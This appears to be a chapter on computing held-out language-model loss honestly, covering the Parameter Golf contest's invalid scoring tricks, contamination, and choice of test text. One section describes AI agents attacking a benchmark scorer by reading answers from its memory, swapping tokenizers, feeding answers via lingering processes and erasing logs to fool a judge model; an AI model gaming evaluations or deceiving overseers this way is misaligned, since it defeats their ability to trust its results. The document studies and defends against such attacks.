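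Those who consider this unlikely for base models appeal to the conditions described above. The model's predictions during training don't affect anything that follows, so a long-term plan could not achieve anything, and any computation used for it would be better used to predict the next token. Training makes small local changes that lower the current loss. A slightly longer-term aim would not help until the model also represented its own situation, and inferring that it is a model in training would do little to help it predict most web text.

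This argument is good but not conclusive. Losses at later positions do shape the network's internal computations at earlier ones, so training can favour preparing information for later use at some cost to the current prediction, but it can't favour changing the later text, which is fixed. The argument also covers only aims that training would have to reward. It is weaker for aims that a network acquires as a by-product of something useful, and modelling people who have aims is very useful for predicting what they write. A base model that continues a swindler's letter has to predict swindling. Its low loss shows that it can represent such a character, but not whether it has aims apart from the characters it represents.

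Some researchers think the dispute starts from a confusion. They say a loss function is a rule for changing parameters, and asking whether a model "wants" low loss mistakes that rule for a desire inside the network. They would ask instead which computations the rule has strengthened. Others reply that it is still useful to know whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss, because training tends to remove behaviour that does. The two positions are compatible, and both support conclusions only about behaviour that occurs in training. The poisoning experiment shows that a model with the planted trigger and one without it could have practically identical loss on clean text but behave quite differently when the tag appears in their input.

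The inference is even weaker for the assistants that people use. They have gone through reinforcement learning after their training on text and may no longer be good predictors, like the Qwen model whose perplexity rose from 13.1 to 34.9 while it learned to answer correctly. Rewards like those from run_tests() have helped form whatever aims such a model has.

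## Scoring held-out text so that the result cannot be faked

A model trained on log-loss has little room to cheat, but a person who reports a held-out loss has much more, because they supply the tokenizer, the byte count, the training data and the code that computes the probabilities. An error in any of these can lower the reported loss by more than months of honest work would. The best public record of such errors comes from Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI ran in spring 2026, where entrants had to publish their code and other entrants scrutinized it.

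### The Parameter Golf contest

The task was to reach the lowest BPB on a fixed set of 50,000 documents (about 151 million bytes) from FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web text. The training code and compressed weights could total at most 16,000,000 bytes. Training was limited to ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and scoring to another ten minutes without network access.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* (2026) reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. Entrants reported most of the scores themselves. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found usable scores for 1,478 submissions, of which OpenAI had verified 61.

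OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244 BPB. Sources give the final record as 1.058, 1.057 or 1.0565, depending on rounding and on which entries they count. The best entry before the 30 April deadline was simonbissonnette's *Progressive context growth* (2026), at 1.05759, which Paudel and Sheshappanavar round to 1.058. They also mention a 1.057 entry dated 1 May that OpenAI accepted. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* (2026), an account by the participant leon2k2k2k, gives that entry's score more exactly as 1.0565. The verified improvement is therefore 0.168 BPB, or 13.7%, while invalid entries claimed improvements several times as large.

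### Six conditions and a decoding test

The contest began with incomplete rules, and participants worked out the first four conditions below while it was running. The other two concern the text.

1. The probabilities for a token depend only on the tokens before it.
2. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one.
3. A program that adapts to the test text scores each piece before learning from it.
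4. The program scores each token once.
5. The tokens allow exact recovery of the original text, and the byte count is that of the original.
6. The test text is absent from the training data.

The first five follow from the link between log-loss and compression. A score is genuine if a receiver who has only the submitted program could rebuild the text from a file of the length the score implies. The receiver doesn't have the next token yet, so a predictor that needs it can't run. The receiver also can't adapt to text that hasn't arrived, or use knowledge gained at the end to decode the beginning. If the probabilities total more than one, the arithmetic coder can't fit their intervals between 0 and 1. If the tokenizer discards information, the receiver ends up with a different text.

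The sixth condition has to be enforced separately, because a program trained on the test text still decodes it correctly. Counting the program's size helps a little. At the final record's compression rate, the validation text would take up about 20 megabytes, so a 16-megabyte entry can't contain all of it, but it could contain enough to win a contest whose last records differed by a thousandth of a bit per byte.

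### Predictors that saw the answer

Many entries added an n-gram model to the neural network. An n-gram model is a running table of which tokens have followed each short sequence so far, and the program uses it to raise the probability of the tokens that usually come next. This is legitimate as long as the table contains only text that the program has already scored.

One popular version had three such predictors. Two of them specialised in the beginnings and the insides of words. To decide whether to apply a hint from these two, the code checked whether the token at the current position continued a word, but that was the token it was supposed to predict. In effect, the program used the answer to withdraw some of its wrong guesses. As leon2k2k2k recounts, a later entry disabled these two predictors and kept the third, which used only the previous 16 tokens and remained in the final record.

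Leaking one yes-or-no answer about each token can improve a score a lot. If 30% of tokens continue a word and the model has no idea which ones, knowing in advance would save 0.88 bits per token. The late entries averaged 3.16 bytes per token, so the saving would be 0.28 BPB, more than the total improvement during the six-week contest. The actual gain must have been much smaller, because a decent model can already guess most word boundaries and this code used the answer only to suppress hints. But the leak took only one line of code, in a program that otherwise worked as described.

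The third condition concerns programs that keep learning while they are being scored. Some entries trained on the validation documents, compressed the weights, and then scored the same documents, which had by then become training text. In *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (2026), the organiser cocohearts excluded such entries, along with others that were over the size limit or lacked evidence.

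Breaking the fourth condition produced some of the lowest scores. aamodbhatt (2026) reported 0.1181 BPB in *Budgeted Two-Pass N-gram Backoff*, but the neural network in the same runs scored about 1.1595 without the n-gram table. The program scored each piece of the text, then added its sequences of up to 12 tokens to the table. The early pieces scored badly because the table was nearly empty, so the program went back and rescored them with the full table, which by then contained those same pieces.

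The submission's checklist stated that it scored tokens before training on them, which was true of the first pass. An organiser closed the submission because the second pass scored tokens that the program had already trained on. The problem should have been obvious from the score alone, because 0.118 BPB means compressing unfamiliar web text to 1.5% of its size, far beyond what the largest language models achieve with thousands of times as many parameters.

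### Probabilities that sum to more than one

Normalisation errors are harder to see, because code can make them without using the answer improperly. The most instructive case involved PPM-D, a compression method from before neural language models, which predicts the next byte from the few bytes before it. It is good at predicting repeated text, such as a long name that recurs throughout a document. Entrants wanted to average its predictions with the network's, but the network predicts tokens and PPM-D predicts bytes. They converted token probabilities to byte probabilities by giving each byte of an n-byte token the nth root of the token's probability.

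Suppose four two-byte tokens each have probability 0.25 and all begin with the same byte. The first byte is certain, so its true probability is 1 and its log-loss is zero. The second byte has four equally likely values, so its log-loss is two bits. Under the entrants' conversion, each token contributes √0.25 = 0.5 to the probability of the shared first byte, and the four contributions total 2.

Without PPM-D, the error doesn't affect the score. Whichever token occurs, its two bytes get a probability of 0.5 each, so the product is 0.25 and the token takes two bits, which is correct. Presumably this is why the method looked safe. But suppose a byte predictor has learned only that the first byte is certain, and its probability replaces the network's for that byte. The first byte then takes zero bits instead of one, while the second still takes one. The total falls from two bits to one, although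 the predictor has no information about which token is coming. Each of the four tokens now has a probability of 0.5. No compressed file could achieve this, because there are only two different one-bit messages.

In *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution* (2026), leon2k2k2k measured the same effect on a real model. The table gives the log-loss, in nats, of each byte of the token " today", which begins with a space. "True" marks values computed from correct byte probabilities, which are found by summing the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same bytes.

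| Byte | Network alone, true | Network alone, spread | With PPM-D, true | With PPM-D, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| space | 0.008 | 1.476 | 0.015 | 0.054 |
| t | 1.519 | 1.476 | 1.554 | 1.514 |
| o | 2.388 | 1.476 | 2.333 | 1.513 |
| d | 4.939 | 1.476 | 5.006 | 1.580 |
| a | 0.000 | 1.476 | 0.061 | 0.103 |
| y | 0.000 | 1.476 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| Total | 8.854 | 8.854 | 9.022 | 4.860 |

The network assigned probabilities close to 1 to the space, the "a" and the "y", and most of its loss came from the "d". Spreading moved some of that loss onto the easy bytes, and PPM-D then received credit for removing it. Over the validation set, adding PPM-D appeared to improve the score from 1.083 to 1.032, but with correct byte probabilities it worsened the score to 1.121.

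At least nine entries, including one of leon2k2k2k's own, used this construction and reported scores between 0.90 and 1.014. Checking them against the four written conditions was not enough to catch the error. *Legality clarification* (2026), a request for a ruling, concluded that three conditions were met and that the second depended on whether the probabilities had to cover tokens or bytes. Its author believed the mixture was properly normalised over bytes, but another participant, sharpobject, then showed that it was not. The organisers left these entries off the leaderboard.

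The problem also affects research on the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that most techniques no longer looked useful when they compared only competitive entries, and that n-gram methods were the main exception. N-gram backoff kept an advantage of 0.080 BPB, and the PPM byte mixture also kept an advantage. However, their filter removed only scores below 0.9, so byte-mixture entries with impossible probabilities would have passed it, and most of the remaining scores are self-reported. So the contest offers much weaker evidence for n-gram mixing than their analysis suggests.

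Another entry reported 0.3922 BPB. Its n-gram table stored counts by hashing, which maps a huge number of possible sequences to a limited number of slots, so unrelated sequences often share a slot and their counts add up. The program calculated the probability of the actual next token by dividing its count by the number of times the preceding context had occurred. This is correct for exact counts, but with shared slots, the counts for the 1,024 possible tokens can total far more than the number of times the context occurred.

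Suppose a context has occurred 10 times and collisions have given each of the 1,024 tokens a count of 3. The program assigns 3/10 to whichever token comes next, for a loss of 1.7 bits. The counts total 3,072, so the correct probability is 3/3,072, or 1/1,024, for a loss of 10 bits, the same as a uniform guess. In *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, AnirudhRahul (2026) reran the entry using the correct total, and it scored 1.5134 BPB, worse than the neural network alone at 1.1474. The entry's author had by then found the same fault and agreed that the whole n-gram gain came from collisions.

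### Altered text and miscounted bytes

Both the total loss and the byte count behind a BPB score can be wrong. The simplest way to reduce the total loss is to make the text easier to predict. mikeapedia submitted a tokenizer that turned all capitals into lower case before splitting the text. This frees vocabulary slots, since "the", "The" and "THE" no longer need separate entries, but the model also never has to predict a capital. The byte count was correct, and mikeapedia found no mismatches when checking it on 15.4 million documents. But a lower-case letter uses as many bytes as a capital, so this check could not detect that the text had changed. Another participant asked for a ruling on whether such scores were comparable with the others, and according to leon2k2k2k the answer was no.

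A later tokenizer, CaseOps, obtained most of the benefit legitimately. It also stores words in lower case, but it puts a special token before each capitalised one, so "The NASA" becomes a title marker, "the", an all-capitals marker and "nasa". The model has to predict the markers, and its loss on them counts toward the score. The original text can be fully recovered, and the program divides the total loss by the number of bytes in that text. The leading entries used CaseOps until the end.

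An incorrect byte count can also distort a score in bits per byte (BPB). When andrewbaggio1 corrected the byte count for one entry, its score rose from the reported 0.9485 BPB to 1.1289, so the original program must have counted about 19% more bytes than the text contained. The error did not affect the model's predictions and would not have changed a loss in nats per token. Publishing both measures, together with the token and byte totals, lets readers catch this kind of mistake with simple arithmetic.

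### Test documents in the training data

On the last day of April, several entries appeared with scores of 1.047 and 1.043 BPB, when the best valid score was 1.0576. These gains of more than 0.01 were unusually large, because earlier ones had been a few thousandths each. The cause was a script for preparing CaseOps data that many entrants had copied from one another. By default, it reserved only the first 10,000 documents for validation and started the training data right after them. The actual validation set was the first 50,000 documents, so 40,000 of them were also in the training data.

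Most of the entrants had inherited the script without knowing about the fault. The author of the 1.043 entry had noticed and fixed it eight days before, but accidentally put it back the same day. In an interim audit on 1 May, recorded in notes linked from simonbissonnette's entry, leon2k2k2k judged 20 of 34 entries leaky and 9 clean, and could not decide on the other 5. Even the 1.0576 entry was in doubt for a time, because its description didn't make clear which copy of the data it had used. Its final description specifies a clean copy with all 50,000 validation documents held out, and the organisers accepted it.

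This case is worrying because having 80% of the test set in the training data improved the score by only about 1%. A small model that trains for ten minutes sees each document at most a few times and can't memorise much, so the results looked like ordinary good work. The two-pass entry was obviously absurd, but nobody could have identified this leak from the scores alone. A large model, or one that repeats its data many times, would benefit far more from the same mistake.

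### Legitimate changes of procedure

Some methods satisfy every condition and still lower the score without improving the model. The baseline program cut the validation text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the first token in a block had no context and the average token had about 512 tokens. Entrants replaced this with a sliding window that moves forward 64 tokens at a time and scores only the newest 64, so each scored token has at least 960 tokens before it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar put the improvement at 0.032 BPB with the model unchanged, almost a fifth of the contest's total improvement. AnirudhRahul's rerun scored one network both ways and got 1.1686 in blocks and 1.1474 with the window.

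The sliding window is fair because a receiver decoding the file would also have those earlier tokens. It takes 16 times as many passes through the network as scoring in blocks. Two BPB figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same context length and the same step. A paper that scores its own model with a sliding window and someone else's in blocks can report an improvement that doesn't exist.

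The leading entries went further by adapting the model during scoring. They scored a piece of a document, adjusted a small set of added weights to fit it, then scored the next piece with the adjusted model. They discarded the adjustments after each document. Some also updated the main model on documents they had already scored. This satisfies the third condition because a receiver could make the same adjustments after decoding each piece, as in the prequential coding that He's compressor used.

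The size of the effect is visible in simonbissonnette's results, which are averages over three training runs:

| Stage | BPB |
|---|---|
| After training | 1.0601 |
| After rounding the weights to fit the size limit | 1.0686 |
| With adaptation during scoring | 1.0576 |

Adaptation lowered BPB by 0.011, more than the rounding had raised it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe some of these methods as adapting to the whole test text before scoring it, which would break the third condition. According to the entry's documentation, however, the program scores each piece before it updates.

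Whether adaptation should count depends on the purpose of the score. For compression it should, because adaptation makes the file shorter. Someone choosing a base model to build on will want to know how well the fixed weights predict, so the relevant number for them is 1.0686. The difference between the adapted and fixed-weight scores is not cheating, but it should not be attributed to what the model learned in training.

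### How AI agents spread invalid methods

The vast majority of entrants told OpenAI that they had used AI coding agents, which made it easy to try ideas and to copy them. OpenAI reports that when an entry that broke the rules produced an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes adopted its method and kept developing it.

On the day aamodbhatt's two-pass entry appeared, another entrant's agent-assisted research notes listed it as about ten times better than the official record and "likely legal", and put n-gram methods ahead of architecture work in the plan. The next day's notes added a score of 0.0274. A second entrant had set three n-gram entries as targets and had to choose new ones when the organisers closed all three.

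Copying the leading entry is sensible, but it spreads scoring errors. Suppose 1% of 2,000 entries contain a fault that lowers the score by 0.1 BPB, while the valid entries near the top differ by 0.001. The 20 faulty entries will then take the first 20 places, and anyone who builds on the best published entry will copy a fault, even if nobody intends to cheat. Human entrants would have been drawn to the same scores, only more slowly, and OpenAI gives no figures separating the agents' part from that of the people directing them.

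Automated checking had mixed results. On some days the organisers received hundreds of entries, too many to read, so they built a bot on OpenAI's coding agent Codex to flag suspicious ones for people to examine. A participant ran a separate program that compared each entry's code with known patterns. It classified AnirudhRahul's correction of the 0.3922 entry as purely neural, with no n-gram table, and recommended accepting it, even though the code was in a folder with "Normalized_Ngram" in its name. Pattern matching can miss code in unusually named functions, and the program's review included a request for readers to report anything it might have missed in one.

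### Fixed data and repeated runs

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, avoids several of these problems by holding more of the procedure constant. Entrants compete to train a model to a held-out loss of 3.28 nats per token on FineWeb in the shortest time on eight H100 processors. They may change the architecture, batch size or sequence length, but not the stream of tokens used for training and validation. Because everyone uses the same tokens, entrants can't tamper with the tokenizer or miscount bytes, and they have no reason to write a new data script. However, the speedrun can't reward a better tokenizer, which was one of the real advances in Parameter Golf.

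The speedrun also requires evidence that a result isn't due to luck. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point reach slightly different losses, so an entrant can keep trying until one run falls below the target. Jordan's rules therefore require enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is at or below 3.28. Suppose an entrant's runs average 3.2785 with a standard deviation of 0.0013. With four runs the p-value is about 0.05, which fails, and with ten it is about 0.003, which passes. Entries that only make the same computation faster are exempt.

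Parameter Golf used a looser cutoff. For a leaderboard update in late April, cocohearts required only p < 0.25, so if two methods were equally good, about one comparison in four would still count as progress. One entry first missed this cutoff, at p = 0.325. Another participant then reproduced it with three more runs. The six runs together ranged from 1.0597 to 1.0621 and averaged 0.0007 better than the previous record. The p-value fell to 0.127, and the organisers accepted the entry. A lenient cutoff is defensible in a contest, where refusing credit for a real improvement is also a mistake. With this cutoff, the order of neighbouring records is weak evidence of which method is better, but the overall fall from 1.2244 is far too large to be noise.

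Significance tests protect only against random variation. The leaky entries would have passed any such test, because every run's training data included the same 40,000 test documents.

### A scorer that the entrant can't touch

Parameter Golf entrants supplied the scoring code along with the model, so the organisers had to read the code to find errors. Organisers can instead withhold the test text and compute the score themselves. *SINGULARITY-BENCH* (2026), by Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, does this for AI agents that build AI systems. In its pre-training task, an agent has 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 processors to train a language model from scratch, using 8 million documents from the public collection OpenWebText. The score is the model's perplexity on 4,007 other OpenWebText documents, which the agent never sees. The agent has no internet access, and the tokenizer is fixed, so perplexities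 are comparable.

The submitted model must also complete 500 private passages by generating their final words, always choosing the most likely token, and it fails if it gets none of them right. A program that achieves low perplexity by copying later tokens has none to copy when it generates the words itself. The threshold is very low, so a competent model with a small leak, like the n-gram hints that peeked at word boundaries, would pass easily. A separate language model also checks whether the perplexity is plausible given the share of passages completed, which should catch a large discrepancy but probably not one of 0.01 BPB.

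Zhou and colleagues tested the scoring against deliberate attacks. They had three AI models study the benchmark's code and propose ways to cheat, and a fourth carry them out. They started with Harbor, a widely used evaluation framework that runs the agent in a restricted environment and the scorer in a more privileged one. This separation failed because the scorer had to run code the agent had written. One attack hid a program in the model's text-generation function, and when the scorer called the function, the program searched the scorer's memory for the answers. Others replaced the scoring functions, swapped the tokenizer after the integrity check, or left a process running that fed answers to the model. Another attack used the agent's connection to its AI provider to generate training text with a stronger model.

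Adding a language-model judge to inspect the submission did not solve the problem. The agent could edit its own logs, so it erased the evidence, and in other cases it left an innocent explanation in the files and the judge accepted it. The eventual design, called Breakwater, adds five safeguards to Harbor:

- It takes fingerprints of the installed programs before the agent starts and compares them afterwards.
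- A router blocks calls to unauthorised AI models.
- All the agent's processes stop before scoring begins.
- The activity log sits outside the agent's reach.
- Submitted code runs in a separate restricted environment, away from the scorer.

Breakwater caught every listed attack, including those that had fooled the judge. This is good evidence that it catches known attacks but much weaker evidence that it catches new ones, particularly since its designers had seen these attacks when they chose the safeguards. On the pre-training task itself, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for a model trained with a published human recipe on the same hardware. The difference is 0.10 nats per token, and the precautions make it considerably more believable than a score the agent had computed itself.

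Isolating the scorer, however strictly, would not have caught the faulty CaseOps script, because the error happened before scoring began. Using private test text would have caught it, provided that whoever prepared the training data never had the test documents.

### Checklist

For anyone publishing a held-out loss, or deciding whether to believe one:

1. Fix the test documents first and record a cryptographic hash of them. Keep the text private if the result matters to anyone's reputation or income.
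2. Search the finished training files for the test documents. Do not rely on the settings of the script that was supposed to exclude them.
3. Convert the tokens back to text and compare it with the original byte by byte. Take the byte count from the original file.
4. Replace the token at some position with a different one and run the program again. The probabilities for that position and all earlier ones must stay the same.
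5. Add up the probabilities over the whole vocabulary at a sample of positions. Do this after any mixing with tables or other predictors, since that is where the errors were.
6. Let a separate program hold the text. It should receive the full set of probabilities before it reveals each token, compute the loss itself, and accept no revisions.
7. Count everything the program needs, including lookup tables, if the score is meant to measure compression.
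8. State the context length, the window step and the computing time. If the model adapts during scoring, give the score without adaptation as well.
9. Decide on the number of training runs in advance and publish all of them, with the loss per token, the BPB and the token and byte totals.
10. Have the model write some text and check that its quality is plausible for its loss.
11. Compress a short excerpt to an actual file and decompress it on another machine that has no copy of the text. Its length should match the reported loss to within a few bytes.
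12. When a score improves far more than the method would lead one to expect, have someone else reproduce it with their own scoring code before anyone builds on it.

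## Choosing the text to test on

A held-out loss, even when computed correctly, measures only how well a model predicts one body of text. In *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B compresses new C++ code to 3.2% of its original size and new English fiction to 9.2%, because code is far more repetitive than fiction. A loss therefore means little unless you know which text it was measured on. Some texts are also much more likely than others to give a misleading score.

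### Fresh or old text

Old test sets let developers compare a new model with results published years ago. But they have also been on the internet for years, so a new model may have trained on them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI found the standard Wikipedia test sets almost entirely contained in GPT-3's training data.

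Near-duplicates, such as reprinted news stories and standard licences, cause the same problem. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) compared models trained on the web corpus C4 with and without its near-duplicates. The models did about equally well on validation documents that had no duplicates, but the model trained on the unfiltered corpus had much lower perplexity on documents with a near-duplicate in the training data. Even a small overlap matters. If 5% of the test text has near-duplicates in training, and the model's loss on that text is 0.3 bits per byte instead of 0.9, its average loss falls by 0.03 bits per byte, about as much as Parameter Golf entrants gained from the sliding window.

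In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of contamination by training models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which holds 5,000 competition problems with solutions. For each number of copies, they fitted a curve of test loss against training compute and estimated the loss it approaches as compute grows. This limit was 3.594 nats per token with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. With a single copy, almost every model's test loss fell below the no-copy limit, although one copy was only about 0.02% of the largest model's training text.

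The models' ability to solve the problems changed only with many more copies. With 10 copies or fewer, they solved almost none, like the clean models. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

The better-supported result from Schaeffer and colleagues is that loss responds to contamination well before task scores do. They also conclude that including one copy of the test set in the training data can lower loss more than training on clean text with infinite compute, but this takes an extrapolation from five small models too literally. Their estimated floor for clean training is 3.594 nats per token, a perplexity of 36. Gemma 4 31B scores roughly 1 nat per token on new mathematics papers, assuming three bytes per token, so the estimated floor is far above the entropy of mathematical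 writing. The size of the contamination effect in today's biggest models is unknown. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text reduced the gain.

### Detecting contamination

Developers who have the training data can search it for the test documents. Copies are often inexact, so a common tool is MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of a few words, uses a hash function to turn each run into a number, and keeps the smallest number. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their distinct runs that occur in both. Suppose the program repeats this with 100 hash functions, divides the results into 20 groups of five, and flags a pair if all five numbers in any group match. It will flag 99.96% of pairs that share 80% of their runs, but only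 about 5% of pairs that share 30%. The method usually misses paraphrases and translations.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they must look for signs in the model's behaviour that it was trained on the test. They can reword the test items, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, and see whether the score drops sharply. They can also shuffle a published test file. A model that consistently predicts the original order better than shuffled ones was probably trained on the file. Test loss that rises after fine-tuning is another possible sign. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate practice problems lowered the test loss of models that had not been trained on the test but raised it for models trained on more than 10 copies, apparently because they forgot the memorised solutions.

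The most widely applicable method is to compare text from before and after the model's training cutoff. Li and colleagues did this with 83 months of text, from 2017 to 2023. Meta's LLaMA models had trained mostly on web data from 2017 to 2020. These are compressed sizes as percentages of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia, 2017–22 | Wikipedia, 2023 | BBC news, 2017–22 | BBC news, 2023 | Papers, 2017–22 | Papers, 2023 |
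|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 37.78 | 37.66 | 36.49 | 37.29 | 33.07 | 33.00 |
| LLaMA 7B | 7.42 | 7.75 | 8.13 | 8.53 | 9.28 | 9.19 |
| LLaMA 65B | 3.57 | 4.67 | 7.24 | 7.99 | 8.39 | 8.38 |

Gzip has no knowledge of earlier text, so it serves as a control for changes in the material itself. It compressed the 2023 versions of Wikipedia at least as well as the earlier ones. LLaMA 65B nevertheless did 31% worse on the 2023 versions (20% according to the paper's prose), and LLaMA 7B only 4% worse, which suggests that the larger model had memorised far more.

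The larger model's 2023 figure is also suspiciously good, at little more than half its figure for news. Li and colleagues followed the same 500 Wikipedia articles from month to month, so the 2023 versions probably contain a lot of text written before the cutoff, despite their recent date.

A model can also score worse on text from after the cutoff because the world has changed and new names and events are harder to predict, so a worse score doesn't prove contamination. *Mind the Gap* (2021) found that models did up to 16% worse on articles published up to two years after their training data ended. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) likewise tracked bits per character by publication date. Gzip can't control for this change because it doesn't use any knowledge of the world.

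### Scoring models on newly published text

The obvious way to avoid contamination is to test on text that didn't exist when the model was trained. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) compares RWKV-7, an open language model, with other models on papers, code, news, fiction and Wikipedia entries from after January 2025. Uncheatable Eval, first released as software in May 2024 (Jellyfish042, 2024), regularly tests models on new text. Its July 2026 edition scores 80 base models on 500 documents in each of 14 categories. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates within the collection and cut each document to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so all models predict the same text.

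Tan and colleagues caution that new pages may repeat old text, that developers don't always disclose training cutoffs, and that later models may train on the published test set. The project's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* nonetheless describes the test as immune to leaks.

Regularly replacing the test text makes progress harder to follow. Gemma 4 31B averaged 6.00% on the July collection but 6.29% on the leaderboard in November, and its Python figure rose from 4.15% to 4.73%. The model had presumably not changed, so the text must have been harder. Evaluators therefore have to score the old models again on each new collection.

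### Public or private text

Anyone can check a score on public text, but the model may have been trained on that text, deliberately or by accident, as happened with the leaked validation documents in Parameter Golf. Private text is much less likely to end up in training data, and company code is a popular choice because companies have so much of it.

OpenAI has tested its models on its internal codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a 2025 recording of OpenAI staff discussing that model's training, quotes one of them calling the codebase "a very good held out" and still "the best thing" for the purpose. It also records a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single repository for a company's code. The staff wanted test text unlike the training data because, if the two are too similar, a change that only helps the model memorise will seem to make it smarter.

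Testing on a company's own code is a sensible internal test, but outsiders can't check it. The code may also include public libraries that every model has trained on. And if engineers write much of the code with the company's own models, those models will predict it better than a competitor's model would.

In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a private test set and a public one. For the private set, they took internal code, dropped short files and copyright headers, excluded repositories with a lot of synthetic data, and had three senior developers review the rest. For the public set, they used GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024. Because new repositories often contain old code, they also removed near-duplicates with MinHash. Publishing results on both sets is a good compromise, since readers can reproduce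 the public results and a large disagreement between the two would be a warning.

### General text or one domain

A broad mixture of text seems the fairest test of a general-purpose model, but someone has to decide the proportions. The July results for Llama 2 13B, which Meta released in 2023, and the much newer Qwen3.5 4B show how much this matters. The figures are compressed size as a percentage of the original, with categories of the same kind averaged:

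| Text | Llama 2 13B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 9.85 | 10.65 |
| News | 7.99 | 9.05 |
| Encyclopedias (2 categories) | 8.05 | 8.72 |
| Scientific papers (5 categories) | 7.33 | 6.79 |
| Code and documentation (5 categories) | 6.12 | 5.34 |
| Average of the 14 categories | 7.23 | 6.98 |
| Average of the 5 kinds of text | 7.87 | 8.11 |

Qwen wins on the official average, in which ten of the 14 categories are technical, but Llama wins if each kind of text counts equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but a reader who sees only the official average wouldn't know that the ranking depends on the weighting. Tan and colleagues found that, across all 80 models, a model's result on code was almost uncorrelated with its result on news after they controlled for overall performance (the correlation was −0.015).

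Someone with a particular use in mind should test on text from that domain, but a good score there may not carry over to other domains. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code. Li and colleagues found that the 7B version compressed 2023 code to 3.48% of its original size, compared with 4.46% for Llama 2 7B. However, it compressed Wikipedia to only 9.37%, compared with 7.54% for Llama 2 7B.

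Document length should also match the intended use. On scientific papers, the 7.2B version of RWKV-7 beat Qwen3 8B by 0.07 percentage points between the first and second kilobyte, but lost by 0.37 points between the 16th and 32nd. Testing on short documents would rank RWKV-7 first, which is the wrong order for someone who works with long ones.

### Human-written or machine-written text

Developers can cheaply generate new, private test text with a language model whenever they need it, but this text gives an unfair advantage to the model that wrote it. If model X writes the text, X's own probabilities are the true ones, and because log-loss is a proper scoring rule, no other model can achieve a better expected loss.

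Suppose people choose between two words 60% and 40% of the time. Model Y gives exactly these probabilities, while model X gives 80% and 20%. On human text, Y has the lower loss, 0.97 bits against 1.12. On text sampled from X, X has the lower loss, 0.72 bits against 0.85, although it is the worse model of human writing. A model trained on X's output will share some of X's advantage on that text.

Xuyang and colleagues therefore banned text that a model had written or processed, and filtered their public code with fixed rules instead of a model. New text is less likely to be in a model's training data, but it is getting harder to exclude text that a model wrote. Writing from before about 2022 is almost certainly human, but models have probably trained on it.

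The November leaderboard has a puzzling result. Spark-X2.6 4B and Qwen3.5 35B both compressed new Python code to about 4.92%, but Spark did much worse on news, at 9.26% against 8.36%. The score alone can't show whether Spark trained on a lot of machine-written code that resembles what people now publish, trained on some of the test files, or is simply very good at Python. Machine-written text is a reasonable choice when a model will be used to read such text, provided that none of the models under comparison, or their close relatives, wrote it.

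### Gwern's proposal for a new Hutter Prize

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (Gwern, 2026) proposes a contest to predict text that hasn't been written yet. Entrants would submit frozen programs, and the organisers would run them, perhaps monthly, on the Wikipedia edits made since submission, after removing vandalism and obvious edit wars. All programs would have the same computing budget for making predictions.

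The size of the program would no longer count. Under the present penalty, a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the saving offsets the extra terabyte. The text's future date would prevent memorisation instead.

Each program would also see the current champion's prediction before making its own, and would earn credit only for improving on it. If the champion gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25 and an entrant gives it 0.5, the entrant gains one bit. The score stays proper because the entrant can't change the champion's loss, and entrants don't have to use compute to reproduce the champion's predictions. Gwern also suggests a small bonus for correct predictions that no rival made. That would weaken the design, because it could reward entrants for overstating the probability of unlikely tokens.

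A more serious weakness is that anyone can edit Wikipedia. With prize money at stake, an entrant could submit a program that assigns high probability to certain sentences and then add those sentences to articles. Well-written edits would pass a vandalism filter. Scoring a random sample of articles, drawn after the edits, would make this harder but not impossible.

### Comparing base and post-trained models

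Uncheatable Eval tests only base models, which makes sense because post-training deliberately moves a model away from predicting web text. An assistant trained to answer politely in a fixed chat format should give a low probability to a rude forum post, so its loss on forums will rise. Reinforcement learning can also raise loss, as it did for the Qwen model that became worse at predicting correct answers while learning to solve more problems.

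Overconfidence can cause part of the increase in loss. If post-training makes the model's probabilities too extreme but leaves the words ranked in the same order, a tester can largely undo the change by flattening all the probabilities by one factor, fitted on separate text. This adjustment doesn't remove the effects of a new style or format. Testing on chat transcripts would instead favor the post-trained model, because the base model has been trained less on them.

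Task scores have the opposite problem, because a base model may know the answer but not give it in a form the grading program can read. Xuyang and colleagues addressed this with Format Annealing, a short round of training that teaches every model the same answer format. They assembled 4,995 coding examples from public sources that the models had probably already seen, removed placeholders such as "todo", and rewrote the examples in the format of the tests. They trained each model for at most four passes through the examples. After each pass, they checked its answers on MBPP+, a set of Python problems, and stopped training once no more than about 1% were empty after processing. Empty answers fell from 136 to 1 for StarCoder2 3B and from 55 to 2 for CodeGemma 2B.

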